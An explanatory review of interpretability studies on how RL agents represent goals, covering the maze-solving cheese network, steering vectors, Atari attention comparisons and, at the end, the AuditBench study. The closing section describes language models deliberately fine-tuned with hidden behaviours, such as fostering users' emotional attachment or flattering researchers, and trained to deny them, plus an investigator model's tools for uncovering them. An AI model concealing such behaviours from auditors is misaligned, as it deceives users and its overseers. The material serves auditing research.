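Choice tests and goal-directedness scores use only an agent's behaviour. An experimenter can also look for the goal inside the network by examining its activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an image. The experimenter can then change some of these activations to see whether the agent goes somewhere else. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues were, as far as they know, the first to locate the representation of a goal in a trained policy network.

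### What the agent's choices depend on

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks with PPO. In training, the cheese appeared on a random free square in the top-right n by n region of the maze, with a different n from 1 to 15 for each network. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which pass small filters over an image and output new images called channels. The network receives a picture of the maze and outputs the probability of each move.

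An agent that only ran to the corner square would often have missed the cheese in training, so this network had to learn something about the cheese too. In new mazes where the cheese can be anywhere, it sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and sometimes to neither.

To find out what the choice depends on, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose at a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would have been that accurate. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the top-right square in a straight line, or farther from the decision square, whether measured in steps or in a straight line.

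The regression avoids a little over a third of the errors that the constant prediction makes. It couldn't avoid all of them even with perfect information, because the agent samples its actions. If the agent turns towards the cheese with probability 0.8 at a decision square, the best possible prediction is wrong one time in five.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. Surprisingly, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese influences the agent's choice, even though the agent has to walk around the walls. They take this to mean that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. But the regression is still right 81.7% of the time without this distance. In a smaller analysis of 13 of the networks, a longer walk made every network less likely to go for the cheese, but the coefficient for straight-line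 distance was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels of 16 by 16. They looked through the channels by eye and found 11 with positive activations at the cheese's location. When they moved the cheese, these activations moved with it.

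A channel can track the cheese's location without affecting what the agent does. Mini and colleagues tested for an effect using activation resampling. They ran the network on one maze, replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from another maze, and computed the action probabilities with the remaining layers. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's location, the agent should act as though the cheese were where it is in the other maze. When the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the replacement should therefore change nothing, even if the walls are different.

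In 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. That replacement would have had no effect if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they must also affect the agent in some other way.

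A second test gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes, and repeated the test with 11 other channels picked at random:

| Channels replaced | Change, cheese in the same place | Change, cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location mattered only for the chosen channels. However, about 70% of the change in the first row (0.88 out of 1.26) also occurred when the location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts and suspect that they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent. Averaging over all squares may also hide an effect concentrated at junctions, since the agent has little to decide in a corridor.

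Resampling can also fail because the agent is confused in one of the two mazes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a stricter version of resampling for a language model that moves through a grid. The researchers moved the goal or the agent, and used only pairs of situations that required different actions and in which the model already acted optimally. The same filter would help when comparing algorithms, since one agent may get lost more often than another.

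### Redirecting the agent with one activation

If the later layers use the 11 channels to locate the cheese, editing those channels should redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to a large positive value (5.5) at the position corresponding to a chosen maze square. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. It did not go to every square they chose, but it does not always go to the cheese either.

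To measure the effect, they used the probabilities of the actions along the shortest path from the start to the target. For a path of t steps, the score is the geometric mean

P = (π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ))^(1/t).

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes and averaged the score over all possible targets. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the target square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit. They infer that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese that they didn't find. A single raised activation may also poorly imitate the pattern that real cheese produces.

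An agent with a score of 0.695 can reach the target far less than 69.5% of the time. If every action on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.695, the agent walks straight to the target in only 2.6% of attempts, compared with 1.3% at 0.647. The score can also be high when the agent prefers to go elsewhere. Suppose the path has one junction, where the agent turns towards the target with a probability of 0.05, and nine corridor squares, where it continues with a probability of 0.95. The score is then (0.05 × 0.95⁹)^(1/10) = 0.71, although the agent nearly always takes the other turn.

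The score therefore needs a baseline, which Mini and colleagues calculated using the unmodified agent. Targets further from the path to the top-right corner were harder to reach with or without an edit, but editing the channels raised the score above the baseline at every distance.

The score also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it always takes its best action, every probability is 0 or 1, so a single wrong step on the path reduces the score to 0. The average over targets is then the share of squares that the agent walks to directly. Comparing this share with the 0.695 of a PPO agent that samples its actions would make little sense.

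### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also changed the agent's behaviour without selecting any channels, by using steering vectors. Let A stand for all 32,768 activations at the chosen layer. The cheese vector is

v_cheese = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese),

with the agent on its starting square in both cases. During the rest of the episode, the experimenter replaces the activations at every step with

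A′ = A + α v_cheese,

where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = 1 adds it. On the starting square, subtracting the vector just restores the activations of the maze without cheese. Turner, who supervised the project, points out that this is no longer true once the agent has moved, because the activations then differ from those used to compute the vector.

The top-right vector comes from a pair of mazes that differ in their walls:

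v_top-right = A(maze with a path opened to the extreme top-right) − A(original maze).

The cheese and the agent are in the same places in both mazes. This follows the paper's appendix and Turner's description. The formula in the main text reverses the order of the mazes and omits the cheese from one.

Mini and colleagues tested both vectors at the decision squares of 100 mazes:

| Vector | Effect of subtracting it | Effect of adding it |
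|---|---|---|
| Cheese | The agent is much less likely to turn towards the cheese | None |
| Top-right | The agent is no less likely to head for the corner | The agent is more likely to head for the corner |

They cannot explain why each vector works in only one direction. Changing α made no appreciable difference in their tests, although in one maze Turner found that the top-right vector had a minor effect at α = 0.5 and a strong one at 1. At 20, the agent's behaviour broke down. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

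A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The top-right vector often works in other mazes, but Turner reports that a vector taken from a small maze drew the agent towards the centre of a larger maze.

Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other 14 networks. Before looking, he gave an 80% probability that it would visibly work on at least seven. By his visual judgement, it worked on nearly all of them. The network with n = 1 never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to reduce, and the one with n = 2 does so too rarely for a clear result. Adding the vector to the network with n = 6 increased cheese-seeking in the one maze he describes, although adding it to the main network (n = 5) had not. The vector's one-way effect may therefore be peculiar to the main network.

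### A location, a pull, or both

These experiments may have found a representation of where the cheese is, a tendency to go there, or both. The distinction matters for measuring goals because an agent could represent the cheese's position and still ignore it.

Most of the evidence suggests that the cheese vector encodes the cheese's location rather than a general desire for cheese. In many mazes, subtracting the vector changes behaviour in the same way as removing the cheese from the image, though Mini and colleagues show one maze where it does not. The vector also doesn't transfer to mazes with the cheese in a different place, whereas a general desire for cheese should. Adding the vector may have no effect when the network already detects the cheese, because there is nothing more to detect.

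Editing channel 55 can draw the agent to a square with no cheese on it, which shows that later layers use the location this channel encodes to choose actions. But the edit specifies only the location, and how strongly the agent is drawn there seems to depend on other parts of the network, because the same edit works for some squares and not for others.

In a simple model, the agent's pull towards the cheese is w × c, where c is the activation at the cheese's location and w is the weight that later layers give it. If one agent has w = 2 and another has w = 0, both represent the cheese equally well, but only the first goes to it. An experimenter who only reads c would conclude that they have the same goal. Editing c and watching the agent also gives information about w, so the experimenter learns more about the goal from the edits than from reading the channels alone.

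The network with n = 1 could provide a useful check, because it never goes out of its way for cheese. If some of its channels also tracked the cheese, they would show that a network can represent where the cheese is without being drawn to it.

The top-right vector is a better candidate for a pull. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that adding the vector raises it. The vector often works in mazes with different walls, which supports this explanation. But subtracting the vector should then lower the priority, and it does not. The vector from the small maze may also encode a location. In the larger maze, the agent went near the middle of the image. Small mazes do not fill the whole image, so if padding surrounds them, the corner of a small maze is also near the middle.

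### Other readings of the maze networks

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined one of the same group of maze networks and again found a pull towards the corner. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%. To check whether it simply preferred going up, they gave it a choice between up and left, where left brought it closer to its target. It moved left with a probability of 96%. They also placed the agent in the top-right corner with a straight path to the cheese on its left, but it moved left with a probability of less than 10%. Each result comes from a single maze, so these examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

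Trim and Grayston also inspected the channels by eye. They found channels in the first layer that responded to walls, paths and corners. In a later layer, several channels responded to the agent's position, but none responded only to the cheese. They suggest that the network may ignore the cheese at this stage or may need deeper layers to recognise it. Since Mini and colleagues did find 11 channels that respond to the cheese, failing to find a goal in one layer is weak evidence that the network does not represent it.

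*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the network with n = 5. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and searched for channels that responded differently. In mazes like those used in training, the path to the cheese almost always led up when channel 121's activations summed to more than 30. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the sum exceeded 30, but this usually took it away from the cheese. Channel 73 behaved the same way for moving right.

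Mazes outside the training distribution show that "go up" is a better label for channel 121 than "the cheese is up", which is wrong. An experimenter who looked only at training mazes could have chosen the wrong label. Interpreting a channel therefore requires observing it under a distribution shift, just as interpreting behaviour does.

Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the agent's rate of finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel influences the agent's movements, but the edit may not have made the agent care more about cheese. An agent in these mazes seldom needs to go up, so weakening any tendency to do so should help it reach the cheese anyway.

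### Agents in other games

Later work on other games suggests that the cheese channels may not be typical. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town on a PPO agent in a game called Heist. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The thesis used a smaller network, with five convolutional layers instead of 15.

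In this network, the same channels responded to every target, but at different levels. In a maze without locks, with one target in each of four arms, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time instead, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. Steering towards or away from a particular target, as Mini and colleagues had done, was far less effective.

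Strongly negative activations appear to have marked the regions the agent still had to visit, and these rose towards zero as it collected each key. Adding a constant may therefore imitate a later stage of the game. Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms sent the agent to the remaining one every time. It avoided the zeroed arms even after the targets were shuffled, so the edit acted on places rather than particular keys. An experimenter who used the same edit to test whether the agent was pursuing the blue key could mistake an effect on one arm of the maze for an effect on the goal.

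The thesis also warns that most successful edits to single channels needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such an edit shows what the network can be made to do, but not necessarily what normally determines its moves. The same caution applies to the value of 5.5 in channel 55, which Mini and colleagues chose because it worked.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a mostly negative result. The author used PPO to train a transformer with about 5 million parameters in Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes (simple predictors) trained on the network's activations predicted several candidate goals accurately. But probes trained on the raw observations did about as well, because what the agent should do next is often obvious from the situation. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did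 not make the agent pursue other goals.

The comparison with raw observations also applies to the mazes, because the cheese's position is visible in the image. Finding that position in the activations therefore tells the experimenter little about the agent's goal. The evidence from Mini and colleagues is stronger because they changed the activations and the agent's behaviour changed as they predicted.

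In Craftax, changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent further on single tasks, such as hunting cows, then transferred the weights that had changed into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copies. The author found no sign of one shared component that could be redirected to any target, and so interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals. This method can give an agent a new goal, but it does not reveal which goal the agent had before.

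A successful edit may also change an agent's plan without changing its goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained probes on an agent that pushes boxes, then added the probes' vectors to its activations. They used the vector for "never" on squares along a short route and a direction vector to encourage a longer one. In the paper's examples, the agent formed a different plan and acted on it. It was still trying to do the same task, so an experimenter who saw only that it turned left instead of right could mistake the new route for a new goal.

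### What the procedure takes from this network

Mini and colleagues made several choices by looking at the network or at its behaviour:

| Part of the procedure | Choice | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | One layer about halfway through | Turner's team tried the cheese vector at every available layer and kept one that looked interesting |
| Channels | 11 of 128 | Inspection by eye |
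| Edit to channel 55 | 5.5 | Adjusted by hand in one maze |
| Edit to all 11 channels | 1.0 | Adjusted to redirect the agent more often |
| Mazes for the top-right vector | One with a path to the extreme corner and one without | The team had noticed that such a path attracts the agent |

A commenter under Turner's post suggests that the cheese vector doesn't really work at other layers, but had not checked recently. If so, a vector's failure in another network would be hard to interpret, because the agent might not have the goal or the vector might have come from the wrong layer.

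The adjusted values also affect the retargeting scores. An experimenter who tries 50 values on one network and five on another will probably get a higher score from the first, even if the agents are equally easy to redirect. For a fair comparison, the experimenter would try the same number of values on each network and then calculate the scores on mazes that weren't used to adjust the values.

The cheese vector is easier to reuse than the channel edits because it needs no list of channels, and Turner could run the same code on all 15 networks. But all 15 had the same architecture and were trained with PPO, each with the cheese in a different region. A difference between two of them could come from the region or the seed, and none of them shows whether a DQN agent or an evolved one would represent the cheese similarly.

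## Matching internal readings between differently trained networks

An experimenter repeating the maze experiments on a DQN agent would first have to find the agent's counterpart of channel 55, which may not exist. Even two networks trained with the same algorithm can store the same information in different units. Networks trained with different algorithms often also have different outputs, and outputs that look alike can represent different quantities.

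### When the policy and the critic disagree

Even within one agent, the result can depend on which part is read. The CoinRun agents kept running through the permeable end wall, although their critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They conclude that the policy and the critic learned different proxies for the coin because the two have different inductive biases, meaning tendencies to favour some solutions that fit the training data over others.

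A DQN agent has no separate critic, but its values can disagree with its choices in a similar way. Suppose its network gives these action values (invented numbers) on either side of the wall:

| Position | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the wall | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Just beyond the wall | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The agent moves right in both positions, although the highest value is before the wall. These values violate the Bellman equation, because moving left from beyond the wall leads back to a position worth 9.5. A network's values can be inconsistent in this way in positions that training did not include. An experimenter who looked for the most valuable position would conclude that the agent seeks the wall, while one who compared the two actions would conclude that it moves right.

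We can compare the action outputs of a PPO agent and an evolved agent, since both have an output for each action. These outputs predict what the agent does, but they give little more information than watching it. The most valuable reading comes from further inside the PPO agent's network, and the evolved agent has no equivalent.

### What four algorithms attend to

Layers before the output are easier to match if the networks have the same architecture. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns instead of only the average. They trained ten agents with each algorithm on each of four Atari games. All the networks had three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 units, and differed only in their outputs.

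The study measured "attention", meaning how much each object in the image contributes to the network's output. The method works backwards from the output. It first calculates how much each of the 512 units contributed and keeps the units that together account for 90% of the total. It then traces each unit's activity back to the pixels and adds up the contributions of the pixels that belong to the same object. The attention to object o is

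h(o) = average over images of Σ Rₖ × Rₖ(o),

where Rₖ is the contribution of unit k to the output and Rₖ(o) is the contribution of the object's pixels to unit k. The researchers used the same 50 images for every agent, so a change in h during training had to come from the weights. The images came from A2C agents, which could have favoured that algorithm, but in Breakout the final results were similar with images collected afresh for each measurement.

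Beylier and colleagues chose the 512-unit layer because all four algorithms have it and it comes immediately before the outputs that determine the action. However, in DQN this layer feeds only the action values, while in A2C and PPO it feeds both the policy and the critic. If the policy and critic have learned different proxies, as they did in CoinRun, attention at this layer could reflect both.

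In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Early in training, before their scores had noticeably improved, agents trained with all four algorithms shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. By the end, DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks to see whether attention to them mattered for behaviour. They measured the change in score as

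Δr = (score with new colours − normal score) / normal score,

so −1 means that the agent scored nothing. DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1 at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them.

In all four games, agents trained by the same algorithm had more similar attention than agents trained by different ones. The separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means complete. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest that a test with 99 random reshuffles can give. Three other methods of tracing outputs back to pixels also showed that the algorithms differed and that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on bricks.

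The study does not show that DQN agents learned to seek bricks, which earn the points in Breakout, while PPO agents learned only to keep the ball in play. A DQN agent that scores almost nothing with recoloured bricks can no longer play, so its behaviour is little evidence about its goal. Attention to an object also doesn't show whether an agent seeks or avoids it. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, an agent has to attend to the ghosts to stay away from them.

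The difference may also come from the replay buffer rather than the learning rule. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO train on recent experience. Beylier and colleagues retrained the DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and a million steps, with three agents per size. Larger buffers increased attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Beylier and colleagues define an algorithm as the learning rule together with its usual settings, so their comparison of algorithms is partly a comparison of buffer sizes.

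A much smaller study found little difference between two of the same algorithms, PPO and A2C. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to hide as much of the image as possible without changing an agent's actions and values. They saw no remarkable difference in what remained visible for the two agents, except that the important features were clearer and more complete for PPO. This fits the Breakout result, where A2C and PPO both gave the bricks about 20%, but Shi and colleagues judged the images by eye.

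Beylier and colleagues came closer to measuring a goal in their own version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward. In another, the agent also earned a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. After training, the researchers gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball they had attended to more, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents trained with a second ball that did not affect the reward still attended to it somewhat and sometimes hit it.

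In this game, attention agreed with a choice test. But every agent used A2C, so an experimenter would need to repeat the test with DQN and PPO agents to learn whether a given level of attention predicts the same preference in all of them. For example, if DQN's replay buffer increased an agent's attention to both balls equally, attention could still rank the balls correctly, but its levels would not be comparable with those in A2C agents.

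### Features in the Atari Model Zoo

An older project also included evolved networks. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, released agents trained on 55 games with seven algorithms: two policy-gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA), DQN and two of its extensions (Rainbow and Ape-X), an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm. All the networks used the same convolutional layer design, and the researchers compared the features these layers learned.

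Networks trained by gradient methods sometimes learned to detect edges in their first layer, while the first-layer filters of the evolved networks were less regular. Each network received the four most recent frames of the game. The gradient-trained networks had larger weights for the current frame than for earlier ones, but the evolved networks did not.

In an Ape-X network trained on the game Seaquest, Such and colleagues found a unit in the third layer that responded to submarines. They found no such unit in the evolved networks, whose activity seemed to be spread over more units. The evolved networks may still have had information about submarines, because a network can represent an object through a combination of units, none of which responds to that object alone.

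The outputs were harder to match. Such and colleagues generated images to activate the first output unit of a DQN network and of a Rainbow network as strongly as possible. Rainbow's image contained recognisable features, such as the submarine's location and the seabed, and DQN's did not. But the two units represent different quantities, because Rainbow predicts a distribution of returns. Its first output is the probability of a low return, whereas DQN's is the expected return of an action.

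Because each run learns its own representation, Such and colleagues compared runs using the contents of the game's memory, which holds only 1,024 bits and describes the game's state in the same way for every agent. A map of these states showed that A2C and the evolution strategy had settled on the same poor way of playing Seaquest, while Ape-X reached different situations. Using the game's memory solves the matching problem, but the map compares only behaviour. Two agents may visit the same states because they share a goal or because neither has learned to get any further.

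### Agents that plan

A planner's learned reward model gives a more direct reading of the goal than attention or features do, as long as the experimenter tests it with the cheese away from the corner. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, the model may have learned to predict reward for reaching the corner rather than for reaching the cheese.

Even so, a shallow search can lead the planner elsewhere. Suppose its reward model predicts a reward of 1 at the cheese, eight steps away, and 0.3 at the corner, four steps away. If the planner searches five steps ahead, it will go to the corner, because its search never reaches the cheese. An experimenter who read the planner's reward model but watched a PPO agent's behaviour could report that the planner seeks cheese and the PPO agent seeks the corner, even if both go to the corner in every such maze.

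Other agents form plans without an explicit model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the study of a box-pushing agent mentioned earlier, researchers trained probes to predict the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto each square. Such a plan consists of squares and directions, so, like the game memory, it has the same meaning for every network. An experimenter could decode plans from several agents at the start of a maze and compare where they lead.

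The absence of a plan is weak evidence about an agent's goal. A network that chooses only its next move may reach the cheese in a maze as reliably as one that plans the whole route. A decoded plan also covers only one maze. If the plan leads through the cheese to the corner, the experimenter still needs to move one of them to find out which the agent is seeking.

### Networks trained by brain-like rules

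Researchers who study local learning rules have compared networks under tighter control, but they have measured other things. In *Beyond accuracy*, Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, with four learning rules, keeping the data, architecture and training objective the same. One rule was backpropagation through time, which follows the exact gradient of the error. The other three approximate this gradient using only signals that a real neuron could plausibly receive.

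The networks learned to classify handwritten digits presented as a sequence, to produce a pattern over time, and to judge whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched. Liu and colleagues measured the generalization gap, training accuracy minus test accuracy. The three local rules produced larger and more variable gaps. They also tended to find solutions where the error surface curves sharply, so a small change in the weights can increase the error considerably. This curvature correlated with the gap.

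A generalization gap measures competence, and none of these tasks separated two candidate goals. But if local rules had the same effect in mazes, agents trained with them would get lost more often and vary more between seeds. An experimenter comparing goals would then need more agents and would have to use mazes that agents from every algorithm could solve.

Matching the agents' competence before comparing them would also help. In one check, Liu and colleagues stopped backpropagation early, when its test accuracy equalled that of a local rule, and found similar trends. The Atari Model Zoo allows a similar comparison because it includes versions of some agents saved when they reached human-level scores.

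Another way to compare networks is to measure how similar their activity is. *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva) uses methods such as Procrustes analysis to compare networks with brain recordings. Procrustes analysis rotates and rescales one set of activity patterns to fit another as closely as possible, so the experimenter doesn't need to match individual units. The same analysis could compare a DQN network with a PPO network on the same mazes.

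But a perfect match would not show that two agents have the same goal. Suppose two networks differ only in the weights that connect the penultimate layer to the actions. Their activity in that layer would match exactly, yet one agent could go to the cheese and the other to the corner.

### Why probe accuracy is weak evidence

Probes also avoid the need to match units, because the experimenter trains a separate probe for each network. Suppose the probes find the cheese's position correctly in 95% of mazes for a DQN agent and in 80% for a PPO agent. This difference does not show that the DQN agent seeks cheese more strongly, because a network can encode a position without using it, as in the earlier example of an agent that represents the cheese but gives it no weight. An agent that avoids the cheese also needs to know its position.

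Some of the probe's accuracy does not come from training, because the cheese is visible in the image. An experimenter should therefore subtract the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture.

The rest may depend on what the algorithm trains the network to predict. In a long corridor, a policy only needs to determine which way to go. A network that predicts discounted return also needs to determine how far away the reward is, because the return rises with every step towards it. DQN training therefore encourages a network to encode the distance to the cheese, while training a policy alone does not. PPO training encourages this in the policy network only if it shares layers with the critic. Probes could therefore reach different accuracies on two PPO agents that behave identically, only because one shares layers with its critic and the other does not. This follows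 from the training objectives, and none of the studies above tested it.

Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of activations and will miss a position that the network stores in a more complicated form.

### Comparing edits by their effects

The experiments on the maze network suggest a better comparison. Instead of asking how well a probe can read the cheese's position, an experimenter can edit the activations that represent it and compare the effect on behaviour with the effect of real cheese. The measure below is a proposal based on those experiments, and none of the studies discussed so far has tried it across learning algorithms. For a chosen target square,

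E = (P_edit − P_none) / (P_cheese − P_none),

where each P is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the target. P_none is the share in a maze without cheese, P_cheese is the share with real cheese on the target, and P_edit is the share without cheese but with activations edited to represent cheese there. With invented results for three agents:

| Agent | No cheese | Edited activations | Real cheese | Effect of real cheese | E |
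|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80 points | 0.5 |
| DQN | 5% | 25% | 45% | 40 points | 0.5 |
| Evolved | 10% | 14% | 11% | 1 point | 4 |

The edit affects the PPO agent twice as much as the DQN agent, but in both it reproduces half the effect of real cheese. E therefore measures how much of the cheese's influence the experimenter has located inside the network, not how strongly the agent seeks cheese. The effect of real cheese is better evidence of that, if the agents are equally competent. The evolved agent almost ignores the cheese, so its E of 4 is meaningless because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero.

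The experimenter should also report the effects before scaling, because scaling can change how the algorithms rank. When Such and colleagues added noise to the images, agents trained with policy-gradient and evolutionary methods lost a smaller fraction of their scores than value-based agents did. But the value-based agents had higher scores overall, so it is hard to say which agents were more robust.

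The experimenter has to construct the edit the same way in every network. A steering vector like the cheese vector is suitable because it can be calculated from the same pair of images for each agent. The experimenter also needs to limit the size of the edit. If they replaced all of the penultimate layer's activations at every step with those for a maze with real cheese on the target, the agent would act exactly as if the cheese were there, and E would be 1 for any agent that responds to cheese. Restricting each edit to a single direction in the activations avoids this, though one direction may carry more of the information in one network than in another.

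Unequal search effort could still spoil the comparison, as it could with the retargeting scores. Suppose every edit has a true E of 0.4 and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest measurement will average about 0.52 among 5 edits and about 0.62 among 50. Remeasuring the chosen edit in new mazes removes this bias, but a longer search is also more likely to find an edit that is truly better, so the number of tries still needs to be equal.

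Agents that use different action rules can also give different results for the same edit. Suppose the corridor to the target has a value of 0.5 without cheese and 1.5 with it, and the other corridor is always worth 1. If an edit produces 40% or 60% of the cheese's effect on the value, E at this junction is:

| Share of the cheese's effect on the value | E, softmax with τ = 0.5 | E, always the best action |
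|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 1 |

The softmax agent responds gradually, while the other agent changes its choice only when the target corridor becomes the better one. Using the same action rule for every agent would help, as would averaging over junctions where the alternatives are worth different amounts.

A network may also store the cheese's position in more than one place. If it has two copies and acts on their average, editing one might give an E of about 0.5. If it acts on the stronger signal, adding a false position to one copy could redirect the agent completely, but erasing the real position from one copy would have no effect. A low E may therefore mean that the experimenter missed a copy. This could be a problem especially in evolved networks, if their activity is as widely spread as it seemed in the Atari Model Zoo. Before comparing agents with unknown goals,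 an experimenter could measure E on agents from each algorithm that are known to seek cheese. If the evolved ones had a low E despite reliably following real cheese, the problem would be the edit.

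## Language models given the same behaviour by different training methods

No one has trained maze agents to pursue one known goal with several algorithms and then examined them all with the same tools. Researchers have come closer with language models. They use different methods to fine-tune copies of a model (train them further on a small dataset) until each copy shows the same unusual behaviour, then test whether an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour can find it. The earlier attempt to recover a toxicity reward by IRL, by contrast, used only PPO.

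Supervised fine-tuning makes the responses in a dataset more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one in each pair more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a grader rewards some of them.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They instilled each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had the behaviour, and the researchers later told these models in a prompt that they were PRISM-4. They also trained every model, in one of two ways, not to admit to its behaviour.

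AuditBench used supervised fine-tuning both for training on conversations and for training on documents, so this part of its design compares datasets rather than learning algorithms. A hidden behaviour is also not always a goal. One model steers conversations so that users become emotionally attached to it, and that attachment could be a goal. Another becomes peppier as a conversation goes on, which may be only a habit. To tell whether attachment is a goal, an experimenter would need a choice test, such as a conversation in which warmth would drive the user away. AuditBench instead measures whether an investigator can name the behaviour.

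The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a classifier decided whether any of them was right. The researchers tried 13 combinations of tools and ran each one 16 times per model.

The black-box tools used only the model's text. They made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message or continue a response the investigator had begun. In "scaffolded" versions, an auxiliary model wrote up to 100 varied prompts for the investigator. The internal tools included sparse autoencoders (which split activations into features that people can label) and steering vectors. The logit lens translates activations partway through the network into words, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

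| Investigator's tools | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text continuation, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Chat and begun responses, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text continuation had a success rate above 80% on models trained on documents, but produced only modest gains on models trained on conversations. This difference fits the training format, because the first group was trained to continue documents.

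Under the weaker form of training against disclosure, internal tools also helped the investigator more with the models trained on documents. The average success rate on those models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with internal tools, while the rate on models trained on conversations stayed at about 34%. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from about 6 points to 13. Under the stronger form, internal tools made the investigator slightly less successful in both groups.

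Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens varied less across groups, but only because they gave little benefit on any of them. Steering towards honesty was harmful on every group. Scaffolded user messages worked well with both training methods for one behaviour, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The investigator found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

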